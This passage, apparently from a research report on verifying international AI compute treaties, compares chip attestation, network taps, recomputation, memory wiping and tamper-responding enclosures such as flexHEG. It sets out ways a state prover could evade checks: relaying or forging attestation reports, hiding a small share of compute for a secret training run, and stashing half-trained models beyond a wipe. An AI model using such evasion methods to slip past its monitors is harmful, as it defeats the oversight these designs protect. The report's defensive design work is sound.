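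Suppose the United States is the prover and China the verifier. In the worst case, AMD helps the American government, which can then forge the AMD report easily. It still needs the Chinese signature, and the Chinese vendor will not help. But the Chinese processor is in an American building, and American laboratories can take apart as many chips of the same model as they can buy. China's confidence would therefore depend almost entirely on how well its own chip resists physical attack. If the roles were reversed, the United States would depend on an American chip in a Chinese laboratory.

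Against a host with no influence over any vendor, a second signature does add work. The chance that it can forge both is

P(both) = P(first) × P(second, given the first)

To use invented figures, if a state had a 30 per cent chance of breaking each of two chips and the chances were unrelated, it would have a 9 per cent chance of breaking both. But the chances are connected in practice, because a laboratory that has broken one processor has the staff, the equipment and probably some of the methods to break the next. If breaking the first chip raised the chance of breaking the second to 80 per cent, the chance of breaking both would be 24 per cent. DDRop interfered with memory protected by both Intel and AMD, because both had left out freshness protection. Vendors may also use the same outside factory, so one dishonest employee there could affect two supposedly independent chips.

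The signatures must also cover the same work. TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's check with a report from a GPU in another computer. Similarly, a prover could run the approved program on the Chinese processor, collect a genuine report, and do the forbidden work on its own machines with a forged AMD report. To prevent this, the verifier would have to make both processors take part in the same job, for example by having each repeat the other's computation and comparing the results.

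Several signatures are most useful where neither state can remove the machines, as in a jointly guarded data centre. A government that had won over its own vendor would still need unsupervised time with the other side's chip. If the machines are in the prover's own building, the government can get that time unless someone else is watching.

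## Guarding and cross-checking machines instead of trusting the chip

A verifier that cannot rely on a chip's signature can try to control where the chip is and who touches it. It can also compare what a machine sends out with what the declared program would have produced. Either approach makes a flaw in the chip matter less, but the verifier then has to trust guards, cables or another set of computers. An attestation report is a poor starting point for physical control because it shows what a machine is running but not where it is.

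### A genuine report from another machine

A verifier usually receives an attestation report over a connection protected by TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two computers exchange random numbers and public keys, calculate a shared secret, and check the server's certificate. They then derive the keys that encrypt the data. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report meant to show that the connection ends inside a TEE running the approved program.

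That only works if the report is tied to the connection. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines seven ways of tying the two together during the handshake. Each puts different data into the free bytes of the report, such as a random number from the client, a value derived from the client's opening message, the server's public key, or a combination of these. The paper models all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and finds that none of them prevents a relay.

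In the simplest relay, the verifier connects to a machine that an attacker controls and sends it a fresh random number. The machine passes the number to a genuine TEE elsewhere, gets back a signed report containing the number, and hands the report to the verifier. The signature, measurement and random number are all correct, but the random number proves only that the report is new, not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. The verifier is therefore about to send its secret tests to the attacker's machine.

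Putting the server's public key in the report makes this harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key. A bug in the program might leak that key, or someone outside the TEE might have supplied it. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes theft of the private key as possible in Cocos AI, a system for running AI confidentially on AMD and Intel processors.

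The flaw arises because the TEE issues its report before the server has proved its identity and before the keys for the data exist, so the report cannot depend on those keys. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw is in this way of combining protocols, not in the chips or in attestation itself. His company sells an alternative, but the researchers' own analysis also assumes the hardware is sound.

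Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues advise requesting the attestation report after the handshake. Their paper *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026) reports that the developer Privasys made this change in September 2026. They still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) had listed both as affected in July and identified Meta's system as the one behind WhatsApp. For services that are hard to rewrite, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing the application or its TLS software.

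A treaty could require one of these repairs, but a prover with a stolen attestation key could still deceive the verifier. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes diversion attacks, in which an attacker uses a key from any single machine in the world to redirect a connection meant for a particular provider. Even a repaired protocol would then connect the verifier securely to a machine in the attacker's laboratory.

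### Certificates for a guarded building

One response is to have someone vouch for where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) does this with a second security chip on the server's motherboard, the trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM records fingerprints of the software that starts on the server and signs them with its own key, which the cloud company certifies as belonging to a machine in its data centre.

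The stronger version of the design is for a customer who rents a whole server and installs the hypervisor. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the host's software and stores the result in the TPM. The TPM releases a signing key only if the measurement matches the expected value. The confidential virtual machine puts a fingerprint of that key in its own attestation report. The verifier can check Intel's certificate for the processor, the cloud company's certificate for the TPM, and the fingerprint that links them. These checks are meant to stop an operator from running the virtual machine at home while presenting a TPM report from an uncompromised server in the cloud.

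Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with TDX. Their design needs a record of software loaded after launch, which SEV-SNP does not yet keep. Their security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but the TEE.fail attack did.

Under Sakurai's TEE Anchor proposal, an organisation signs the identifiers of its own chips. This does not require a TPM, so it avoids the TPM's vulnerabilities and the 300 to 550 milliseconds a TPM report takes. A key stolen from an unregistered chip also fails the TEE Anchor check.

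Both designs depend on a trustworthy host. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, relying on the cloud company to protect its reputation. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. In a treaty the host is the prover, so it would be vouching for itself if it issued the certificate.

The two states could issue the certificates jointly instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes as a costlier alternative, comes closer to this. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of where each chip is. They add a machine by majority vote, after checks that can include an in-person visit and radio tags that show tampering. Rival states would presumably insist on unanimity. Even then, the register would only record that inspectors had seen a chip in a guarded room. If the guards later left the prover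 alone with that server for an hour, the server's certificate would still be valid.

### Inspection first, then a record

Harack and colleagues therefore begin with joint inspection and monitoring. Their two routes differ in what produces the cryptographic commitments to each job, and so in what the verifier must trust.

If the prover's own chips produce them, the verifier has to trust those chips and be sure that nobody copied their keys before the inspectors arrived. If devices on the network produce them, the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chips, but does have to trust the devices and the inspectors' finding that no other cable leaves the room.

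In both routes, the prover's encrypted data ends up in the neutral data centre. The machines there must keep each state's secrets from the other and report the verdict accurately.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They base this on pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread a training run over many small sites at little cost, and that a treaty might cover the AI used by armies and intelligence agencies.

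An intelligence agency might refuse to send its data abroad even when encrypted, since a rival could keep a copy and hope to decrypt it later. Cankaya's design avoids this risk by keeping all confidential data inside the prover's data centre.

### Recording what crosses the cable

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information between an AI cluster and the outside. The servers would be divided into groups that can reach the outside only through monitored cables. A group can be as small as a few hundred AI chips for inference, but it may have to include the whole cluster for training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a tap can easily record.

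When a user sends a question to a model, the question enters the group over a monitored cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with file transfers and other traffic. The tap copies everything, calculates a hash for each batch of packets, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Because the tap does not interpret the data, its designers can build it from fixed circuits with no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

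The prover stores the traffic or a way to reproduce it, and lists which hashes belong to which job. Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the corresponding data.

The prover also takes a risk, because a device that the verifier relies on now sees all the prover's traffic in readable form. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests placing an optical splitter on the tap's output, so that the prover gets a copy of every bit and can recalculate the hashes. A dishonest tap might still hide messages in the timing or brightness of its signal. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and sends it on as new light with altered timing. Another splitter gives the verifier's device a copy of what the prover forwarded.

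The splitters and one-way links are the only parts that both sides must trust. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

### Three machines and one verdict

The data behind the chosen hashes go into the isolated room at the prover's site. The room holds at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the hashes, repeats the computation and runs an agreed program to decide whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed. A verdict requires all the sets to agree, so the prover's computers could block a damaging verdict by disagreeing, but the disagreement would start an investigation.

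A trusted set of computers need not include a fast AI chip. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple machine gives the inputs to an ordinary AI chip but withholds the answer that the prover claims to have obtained. The small machine then compares the chip's result with the claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot pass the check by repeating that answer.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A large model performs billions of such additions.

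Cankaya argues that the prover can record everything that determines their order: the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split between chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last changes during inference. Cankaya has reproduced results exactly for a small, four-billion-parameter model, using software not yet optimised for speed.

Some parts of the system are much further along than others. Stock exchanges and armies already use network taps, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* mentions prototypes for AI verification by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026. According to Fides, an open-source testbed, Amodo has graded 17 areas of engineering work the approach needs. It rated only four as active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

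| Component | What it must be trusted to do | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and guards | Keep either side from altering or bypassing machines | Long used in arms control, but not between rivals in AI data centres |
| Network taps | Hash all traffic on a cable and send nothing else | Ordinary taps are on sale; versions for AI verification are prototypes |
| Splitters and one-way links | Copy light, or pass it in one direction only | On sale, and simple to inspect |
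| Commitments | Prevent the prover from changing data later | Standard cryptography |
| Random challenges | Select jobs the prover cannot predict | Simple mathematics; the states must agree on a procedure |
| Recomputation | Reproduce an honest result exactly | Shown on a small model |
| Isolated room | Give a correct verdict and leak nothing else | Simple nuclear precedents; nobody has built one for AI |
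| Memory wiping | Leave no space for hidden data | First experiments |

The nuclear precedents include CIVET, a system that analysed radiation measurements from warheads and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Its task was far simpler than rerunning a language model.

### Hidden work that sends nothing out

A tap can only record traffic, and a training run may produce very little until it is finished. In Gloria Z's example of a site with 10,000 GPUs, a prover that diverts one per cent of the capacity reaches the threshold of 10^24 operations in about 116 days, and every attestation report during that time could be genuine. The prover could bring in the training data in an ordinary file transfer, then train on 100 GPUs with almost no further traffic. The verifier might compare the declared jobs with what the chips could have done in that time, but a gap of one per cent could easily be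 idle time.

Memory wiping would make such a run much harder to sustain. The verifier fills all the memory in a group of servers with random data that the prover cannot compress, then asks for randomly chosen pieces within a very short time limit. A server that had reserved some memory for a hidden model would have to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading them from another server takes one to two microseconds, while reading local memory takes 0.2 microseconds or less.

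If the verifier wiped every group once a week, a hidden run on one per cent of the site could perform about 6 × 10^22 operations, or six per cent of the threshold, before losing its progress. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. A weekly wipe lasting five hours would take up three per cent of the prover's computing time.

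The prover could evade the wipe by saving a copy of the half-trained model somewhere it does not reach, such as spare capacity in the drives that normal commands cannot erase. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Until somebody shows this, inspectors might have to disconnect the servers from each other during a wipe.

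### How many jobs to recompute

A prover could instead leave the forbidden work in the record and describe it falsely. If one per cent of the recorded computation is false, 299 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection. Falsifying less would force the verifier to make more checks, but the forbidden work would then take longer. At the example site, these two effects cancel out.

| Share of computation falsely declared | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection | Checks per day |
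|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 12 days | 29 | 2.5 |
| 1 per cent | 116 days | 299 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 per cent | 3.2 years | 2,995 | 2.6 |

The verifier therefore needs fewer than three checks a day at this site, however patient the prover is. For a million GPUs of the same speed, it would need about 260 a day.

These figures assume that the verifier samples in proportion to the amount of computation, for example by recomputing a random slice of a long job. If the verifier were equally likely to check every job, the prover could put all the forbidden work into one enormous job among millions of small ones. The table also assumes that a check always detects a false description. If it did so only half the time, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

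### Whether states would accept the inspectors

These measures require foreigners in or near some of the prover's most sensitive buildings for as long as the treaty lasts. An inspector could plant a device, and an intelligence service could recruit a guard. Cankaya would address these risks by automating most of the checking and letting only hashes and verdicts out. The verifier's sensors would send nothing except an alarm, and inspectors from different backgrounds would watch one another.

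States have accepted permanent inspection before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors were stationed for 13 years at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors at a plant in Utah. These inspectors worked at the gates and checked what came out, whereas inspectors looking for interposers or extra cables in AI data centers would have to enter the server halls. The precedent is therefore better evidence that states will tolerate inspectors for a long time than that they will let inspectors inside.

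A system that collects less information might be easier to accept. MIRI proposes limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips and measuring only the amount and rate of that traffic. Its experiments indicate that such limits can separate training from inference. The measurements would not reveal the traffic's content, but they also could not show whether a permitted model had answered a forbidden question.

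### Links the taps do not see

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes countering hidden links by radio, power line or sound with enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, with parts costing an estimated one per cent or less of the monitored cluster. The protection from a limit of about a kilobit per second depends on what the prover wants to hide. A model that occupies a terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so copying it out at that rate would take about 250 years. The same link could carry nearly 60 tokens of text per second, at 17 bits per token, which is faster than anyone reads. The defence would thus keep a secretly trained model inside the building, but it would not stop a few officials from using it through the link, and an answer of only a few pages about a weapon design could be valuable.

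### Chips in the isolated room

Each state still needs chips that it trusts for the isolated room. This may be realistic for the United States and China, which can each make simple processors at home. A smaller state would have to rely on an ally's chips. The prover also has to let the verifier's computers handle its models and its users' text, where Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could be serious. A rigged machine could signal one bit by giving a wrong answer at a chosen moment, so the two states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

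The main argument for the room is its small size. It might hold only three racks, so both states could guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre. They could also fill it with simpler chips in enclosures that react to tampering, though this would require new hardware.

Cryptography might eventually replace the room. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given computation produced a given result without revealing the data. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, one such proof system, proved one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, the 299 checks in the example would take one GPU less than three days. But the largest models are many times bigger, and these proofs use whole numbers, so they do not yet reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip.

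### What a field trial should measure

A trial could begin with one group of a few hundred AI chips doing real work. One team would play the prover. It would know all the defences and have several months to try to hide one per cent of the computing capacity. If it kept that capacity hidden for 116 days, the system would have failed at the task in the example, however well the taps worked. A second team would play the verifier and try to steal a planted secret through the taps or from the isolated room.

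The honest operator's results would be just as important. Engineers do not yet know how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic they can explain by recomputing it, since much of it comes from logins, file transfers and management software. They also need to know how often an honest operator's job fails its check. If this happened once in 10,000 checks, a verifier making 260 checks a day would get a false alarm roughly every five and a half weeks. That is few enough for friendly states to investigate, but rivals might see each alarm as an accusation.

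The organisers should also test the inspectors, for example by hiding interposers in a few servers and extra cables in a few walls, then counting how many the inspectors find and how long they take. Two allied governments could run all of these tests on AI chips they already own, before anyone negotiates a treaty.

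## What purpose-built secure hardware would have to do

Guards, network taps and repeated computations compensate for chips that cannot keep secrets from their owners. Better hardware would need less human monitoring, and the attacks on today's chips show fairly clearly what that hardware would have to do.

| What went wrong | What new hardware would need |
|---|---|
| Interposers recognised repeated ciphertext and kept old data in memory | Encryption that changes with every write, and a way to detect old data |
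| Voltage faults and fuse-burning exposed root secrets | Keys that survive physical attack, or that the device erases first |
| Hypervisors spied on protected programs and disturbed them through shared caches and cores | A separate processor that runs only approved code |
| Verifiers could not read firmware or compare a chip with its design | An open design, simple enough to check in the finished chip |
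| One company could certify false keys | Keys and updates that no single state controls |

These requirements favour small, simple devices, but AI accelerators are among the most complex objects people make. Designers therefore need a small part, trusted by both states, to supervise a large, untrusted part.

### How an integrity tree detects old data

Engineers already know how to guarantee freshness, usually with an integrity tree. The tree starts from message authentication codes like those in TDX's optional mode. These codes don't guarantee freshness on their own, because an attacker can restore an old block along with its matching code.

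The processor therefore computes further codes over the codes. It takes the codes of eight neighbouring blocks and computes

parent = MAC( key, code 1, code 2, …, code 8 )

where MAC is the function that produces a code. It combines eight parents in the same way and continues until only one code remains. This last code, the root, stays inside the processor, while the others go into ordinary memory.

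Suppose a monitoring program's running total rises from 100 to 250. The processor writes the new total and its code, then updates every code above it up to the root. If the prover restores the old block and its old code, they match each other but not their parent. The prover can also restore the old parent and everything above it in memory, but the root on the chip has changed, so the check fails there. The check catches a dropped write, as in DDRop, for the same reason.

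An 8-byte code for each 64-byte block adds 12.5 per cent to the storage, and the tree's higher levels bring the total to about 14 per cent. One terabyte contains 2^34 blocks, and each level has an eighth as many codes as the one below, so the tree needs 12 levels.

The extra time matters more than the extra storage. To check a block, the processor must fetch codes from each level of the tree until it reaches one already cached on the chip. With a 128-kilobyte cache, a read from a random address would need about seven extra memory reads if one terabyte were protected, but only three or four if 512 megabytes were, because a larger share of the tree would fit on the chip.

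This is why a tree suited early SGX, which protected a small region of memory, in some versions only 96 megabytes. Programs that needed more had to keep moving data in and out of that region, which was slow. Intel gave up the tree on servers so it could protect a terabyte.

In *SecDDR*, Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues simulated how much tree-based replay protection slows programs on a four-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their baseline was a design like Intel's TDX, which has authentication codes but no replay protection. A tree with eight branches per node made programs 38.8 per cent slower on average. Trees with 64 and 128 branches per node, which have fewer levels, slowed them by about 16 and 14 per cent. Programs that jump around in memory, such as those that search large graphs, slowed the most.

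The wider trees store compact counters, which also make the same data encrypt differently at every write. This would stop an attacker from compiling a dictionary of ciphertexts like the one in TEE.fail. Today's servers use AES-XTS, which has no such counters, so a vendor would have to replace the encryption as well as add the tree.

A slowdown of 14 per cent might be tolerable under a treaty. Most of an AI server's computation happens on its accelerators, so slowing the main processor would probably slow the whole job by less. But the simulated machine had only 16 gigabytes of memory, and a larger memory would need a taller tree, which could increase the slowdown.

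### A cheaper method that trusts the memory module

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues propose a design without the tree. The processor and one or more chips on each memory module share a secret key and a counter, which both sides advance with every transfer. The processor uses the counter to encrypt each authentication code it sends to the module, so an old code replayed on the wires decrypts to the wrong value. If an interposer drops a write, the counters no longer match and later reads fail. DDR5 memory lacked this protection against DDRop.

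In the simulation, this design ran within 1 per cent of the speed of AES-XTS encryption alone, and within 3 per cent when the encryption used counters. A treaty would need the version with counters, because the version without them still produces repeated ciphertext.

The saving comes from trusting more hardware. Memory makers would have to put a secret key into some of their chips and certify it, and the design does not defend against attackers who open a chip's package. A state-level attacker could extract the key from one of those chips and presumably build a fake memory module that returned old data. An integrity tree still works even if the prover controls everything outside the processor.

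Fang, Tegge and colleagues (2026), in *YAVIN*, go further and design a system in which the memory itself computes on protected data, with authenticated encryption between processor and memory. They report overheads of 34 per cent for language models that use 8-bit numbers and 9.3 per cent for those that use 32-bit numbers. The system is designed for small devices at the edge of a network, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in a data centre.

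Server vendors do not seem close to selling a fix, as Sakurai noted, and their customers have so far preferred larger memories. A processor built only for verification could avoid this trade-off between memory size and protection. If its program and records fit into a few megabytes of on-chip memory, no secrets would cross the wires to external memory, and it would not need an integrity tree.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

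Keeping everything on one chip does not protect it from someone with a laser or an ion beam. Banks face a smaller version of this problem with the keys that protect card payments, which are stored in hardware security modules. A typical module is a circuit board sealed in an envelope that contains fine conducting tracks. A sensor, which runs on a battery when the module is unplugged, measures the resistance or capacitance of the tracks. If someone drills through the envelope, the measurement changes and the module erases its keys.

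Engineers call such an enclosure tamper-responding. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows afterwards that somebody has opened it. It can be as simple as a seal of glitter in glue. An inspector photographs the seal's random pattern and later compares the seal with the photograph. A tamper-evident enclosure needs no battery, but it helps only if inspectors come back, and by then the prover may have copied the key.

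The American standard FIPS 140-3 sorts security modules into four levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection, and Level 2 requires that tampering leave signs. Level 3 also requires the module to respond when somebody opens a cover. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) names IBM and Private Machines as sellers of Level 4 devices.

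The best-known successful attacks on such modules bypassed the envelope. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University exploited a software flaw to export a key from an IBM 4758, which had the highest certification of its time. They used a circuit board that cost about $1,000 and about two days of computation. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of Ledger took over another maker's module through its software and extracted all its secrets. Physical sensors have failed too. In 2008 another Cambridge group used a paper clip and a needle to tap the data lines of two certified payment terminals through places the sensors did not cover.

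Payment terminals are much cheaper and weaker than Level 4 modules. Petrie and colleagues conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but they do not know whether a state could defeat one or how much each additional device would cost. A state that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, also lists protection against state attackers as an open challenge.

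### Putting a hot chip in a sealed box

A bank's security module gives off little heat. An H100 gives off about 700 watts from a piece of silicon the size of a large postage stamp, and all of it has to pass through the enclosure. For a flat layer,

temperature difference = heat × thickness / (conductivity × area)

Petrie and colleagues apply this to a copper wall two centimetres thick, pressed directly against the chip. The chip would be about 42 degrees hotter than the outside of the wall, a difference the chip could survive.

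The sensors are harder to accommodate than the copper because their tracks often run through plastic film, which conducts heat about two thousand times worse. By the same formula, a tenth of a millimetre of this film over the chip would add more than 400 degrees. Spreading the heat over fifty times the area first would cut that to less than ten degrees. One proposal is therefore to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second liquid circuit at the boundary. Another is to use metal-coated foam that lets air through, and to detect changes in the foam's shape with radio signals inside the box. When Petrie and colleagues wrote, researchers had tested this kind of radio detection only against metal probes.

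A bigger box around several accelerators would be quicker to design because it wouldn't have to fit one chip closely. Harack and colleagues also think some rules are better applied to a group of chips than to a single chip, because the models that matter most run on many chips at once. But accelerators break down often, and technicians could not replace one without opening the box. A successful break-in would also give the attacker all the chips inside.

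False alarms would be expensive if each one destroyed an accelerator. They would also help the prover hide failed break-ins, because a chip destroyed by a false alarm would look the same as one destroyed during a break-in. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, the prover could hide a few failed attempts if false alarms normally destroyed ten accelerators a year, and dozens if they normally destroyed 500.

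### FlexHEG

The flexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues combines most of these ideas. It puts each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-responding enclosure with a secure processor, a separate chip of open design. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this chip. Because the processor runs only approved code, it shares no caches or cores with the prover's software.

The secure processor can encrypt, sign or block what passes through it, and a connection called the interlock lets it stop the accelerator from carrying out instructions it has not approved. To limit the size of a training run, each secure processor would count the operations behind every intermediate result and pass the count on with the result to the next processor, which would add its own. The total for a finished model would then be available without anyone having to reveal how the model was trained,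 and the processors could stop a run that reached the agreed limit.

If someone breached the enclosure, the device would have to erase its keys and disable the accelerator. One way to disable the accelerator would be to scatter thousands or millions of one-time switches through its circuits, with capacitors to power the switching even if the attacker cut the electricity. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker couldn't repair these switches with an ion beam. Another way would be to burn the chip with a reactive powder called nanothermite, which would be harder to undo but could make manufacturing dangerous.

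The hardware would also have to encrypt the links between accelerators. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours, and Petrie and colleagues roughly estimate that encrypting all of this traffic on the chip's ordinary circuits would take about 3 per cent of its computing power. Their estimate leaves out authentication. Dedicated circuits could handle the encryption instead.

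The small processor also cannot fully check the accelerator. It can see the data crossing the boundary, but if the accelerator's design is secret, it may not be able to trust what the accelerator reports about its own memory and activity. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the small processor could recompute randomly chosen steps of the accelerator's work.

In 2025 Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors developed the proposal in three further papers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sets out the whole system and renames the secure processor the guarantee processor. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they compare versions that range from new firmware on existing chips to custom hardware, and argue that developers could have such mechanisms by 2027. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers two kinds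 of treaty, one in which the devices only report what the accelerators do and one in which the devices enforce the rules themselves.

If a treaty required only reports, the design could omit some of its riskiest parts. A device that has lost its keys can no longer sign reports, so the verifier would know something was wrong, and the device might not also need to destroy the accelerator.

### Who may change the rules

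The devices would accept new rules only with signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as four out of five. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that a device should stop its accelerator unless it receives a fresh signed licence every few months, so that an owner cannot ignore an update. The licence can arrive on any medium, so the site does not need an Internet connection.

Choosing how many signatures to require is difficult when two of the parties are rivals. If four of five parties can change the rules, one rival could join with the three neutral parties against the other. If both rivals have a veto, either can block a security patch. If the chips stop working without a new licence, whoever can block the licence can switch off the other side's data centres.

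To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues would let any chip return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on how many accelerators can work together. This protects owners from blackmail, but it also lets them escape later rules they dislike, so the basic rules would have to be strict enough for the treaty to rely on.

To avoid relying on one country's chips, each enclosure in the proposal could also contain three secure processors from different manufacturers, running the same program and voting on the result. A single corrupt processor could not get a false report through, but it might still disrupt the accelerator's work. The states could therefore require all three processors to agree before the device signed a report of compliance, but only two of three to keep the accelerator running.

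### What an open design leaves unproved

Parts of such a processor already exist. OpenTitan, which the British non-profit lowRISC develops with Google and other partners, is a design for a complete small security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a block that chip makers build into larger processors to measure firmware and sign reports. Anyone can read both designs, test them and publish any flaws they find.

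A published design does not prove that the installed chip matches it. OpenTitan's main processor is Ibex, an open core for which Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor by swapping lookalike cells. Reviewers of the published design would not find such a change, because an attacker would make it afterwards. The open design also excludes some parts, including the factory's own cell libraries and some analogue circuits.

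Caliptra is also limited because it occupies only a small part of a closed chip. The circuits around it deliver the firmware it measures, and a verifier who cannot inspect those circuits does not know whether the rest of the chip runs that firmware.

Older manufacturing methods would make a separate chip easier to inspect. Petrie and colleagues suggest using FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Their regular structure makes irregularities easier to find. Loading a different but equivalent configuration each time would also make it hard for a factory to know where to put a backdoor.

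The keys would still need a trustworthy origin. Caliptra's design lets a later owner add random bits to the secret from the factory, so a factory that kept a copy of that secret could no longer calculate all the device's keys. Under a treaty, both states could add bits at a joint installation. Gloria Z also mentions the physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so the manufacturer doesn't have to write one in. Inspectors would still have to witness the first reading of each chip's public key. Despite their name, these functions can sometimes be cloned. In 2013, researchers in Berlin used an ion beam to make one chip reproduce another's supposedly unique pattern.

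### New AI chips or separate devices

States could put the new functions inside future AI chips, build an enclosure around each accelerator, or install separate devices elsewhere in the data centre.

| | Inside new AI chips | FlexHEG enclosure | Separate devices from older production lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Several years before they form a meaningful share of AI computing | A 2024 goal of two to four years to manufacture at scale | Perhaps several months of focused work |
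| Cost | Part of an advanced chip design, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars | Under $5,000 for a planned prototype, mostly for its AI processor; production cost unknown | A design goal of under 10 per cent of the monitored hardware |
| Existing chips covered | None | Few, unless engineers can adapt the enclosure to them | Potentially all those at declared sites |
| Main difficulty | Chip makers would have to open their designs and factories | Strength of the enclosure, and heat | Guards must ensure that no traffic bypasses the devices |

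The figures are not equally reliable. Harack and colleagues' hopeful estimate of several months covers only the devices, not deployment at scale. The $5,000 prototype uses parts already on sale, and its designers do not intend it to meet all their security requirements.

In 2018, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing a new chip cost about $540 million with 5-nanometre features and about $50 million with 28-nanometre features. A simple verification device would cost less to design than a typical 28-nanometre chip. More importantly, both the United States and China have factories that can make 28-nanometre chips.

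How quickly new chips displace old ones depends on growth. If installed computing power doubles every *d* months, and every chip sold from now on has the new mechanism, then after *t* months the new chips provide

share = 1 − 2^(−t/d)

of the total, ignoring old chips that people discard. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, new chips would provide 56 per cent after one year and 92 per cent after three. If a treaty slowed the growth so that doubling took twenty months, they would provide only 71 per cent after three years. The clock also starts only when the new chips go on sale.

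Even 92 per cent would leave a large gap, because a hundred ordinary GPUs are enough for a serious hidden training run and several million AI chips are already in use. The states would have to register, monitor or destroy existing chips regardless of what they did about new ones.

### The case against waiting

The old chips are the strongest reason not to postpone a treaty until better hardware exists. The argument is that if they need outside checks anyway, states might as well extend those checks to the new chips. A state that insisted on flexHEG first would also have no verification during the years of waiting, when AI could advance a long way.

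New hardware would also start with no track record. SGX was a purpose-built security design too, and researchers took years to find many of its flaws. The IBM module had an excellent enclosure, but its software contained a mistake. FlexHEG would add new targets, such as the signing keys for updates. An attacker who stole enough of these keys could loosen the rules on every device or, if the keys also controlled licences, stop a country's AI computing.

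The states also have to agree on who makes the devices, but chip makers guard their designs and factories closely. China's government has already questioned NVIDIA about alleged remote shutdown functions in its chips. Under FlexHEG, China would have to knowingly accept a shutdown function, relying on an open design and a vote on updates as safeguards.

Advocates of new hardware can answer some of these objections. A treaty that worked would presumably still need its guards and inspectors long after today's chips had worn out. O'Gara and colleagues add that hardware takes so long to change that research must start before governments want the result. Developing a device does not oblige anyone to install it. The companies might also have a reason to help, because governments that could check how customers used chips might restrict exports less. However, O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments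 would need extremely high confidence before lifting existing controls.

The case for purpose-built hardware is weaker when it comes to undiscovered flaws. An open, single-purpose processor should have fewer flaws than a server chip, and more people can look for them, but only years of attacks would show how many remain. Until then, a cautious verifier would keep the outside checks in place, so the new hardware would save it little money.

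The dispute over manufacture would be easier to resolve if the trusted device were simple. Two states that could never share a factory for advanced accelerators might both be able to make and inspect a small 28-nanometre processor. They would still have to trust the enclosure, which they cannot test with a microscope. The case for building the hardware first therefore depends mainly on how well an enclosure withstands attempts to break in.

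### What a red team could settle

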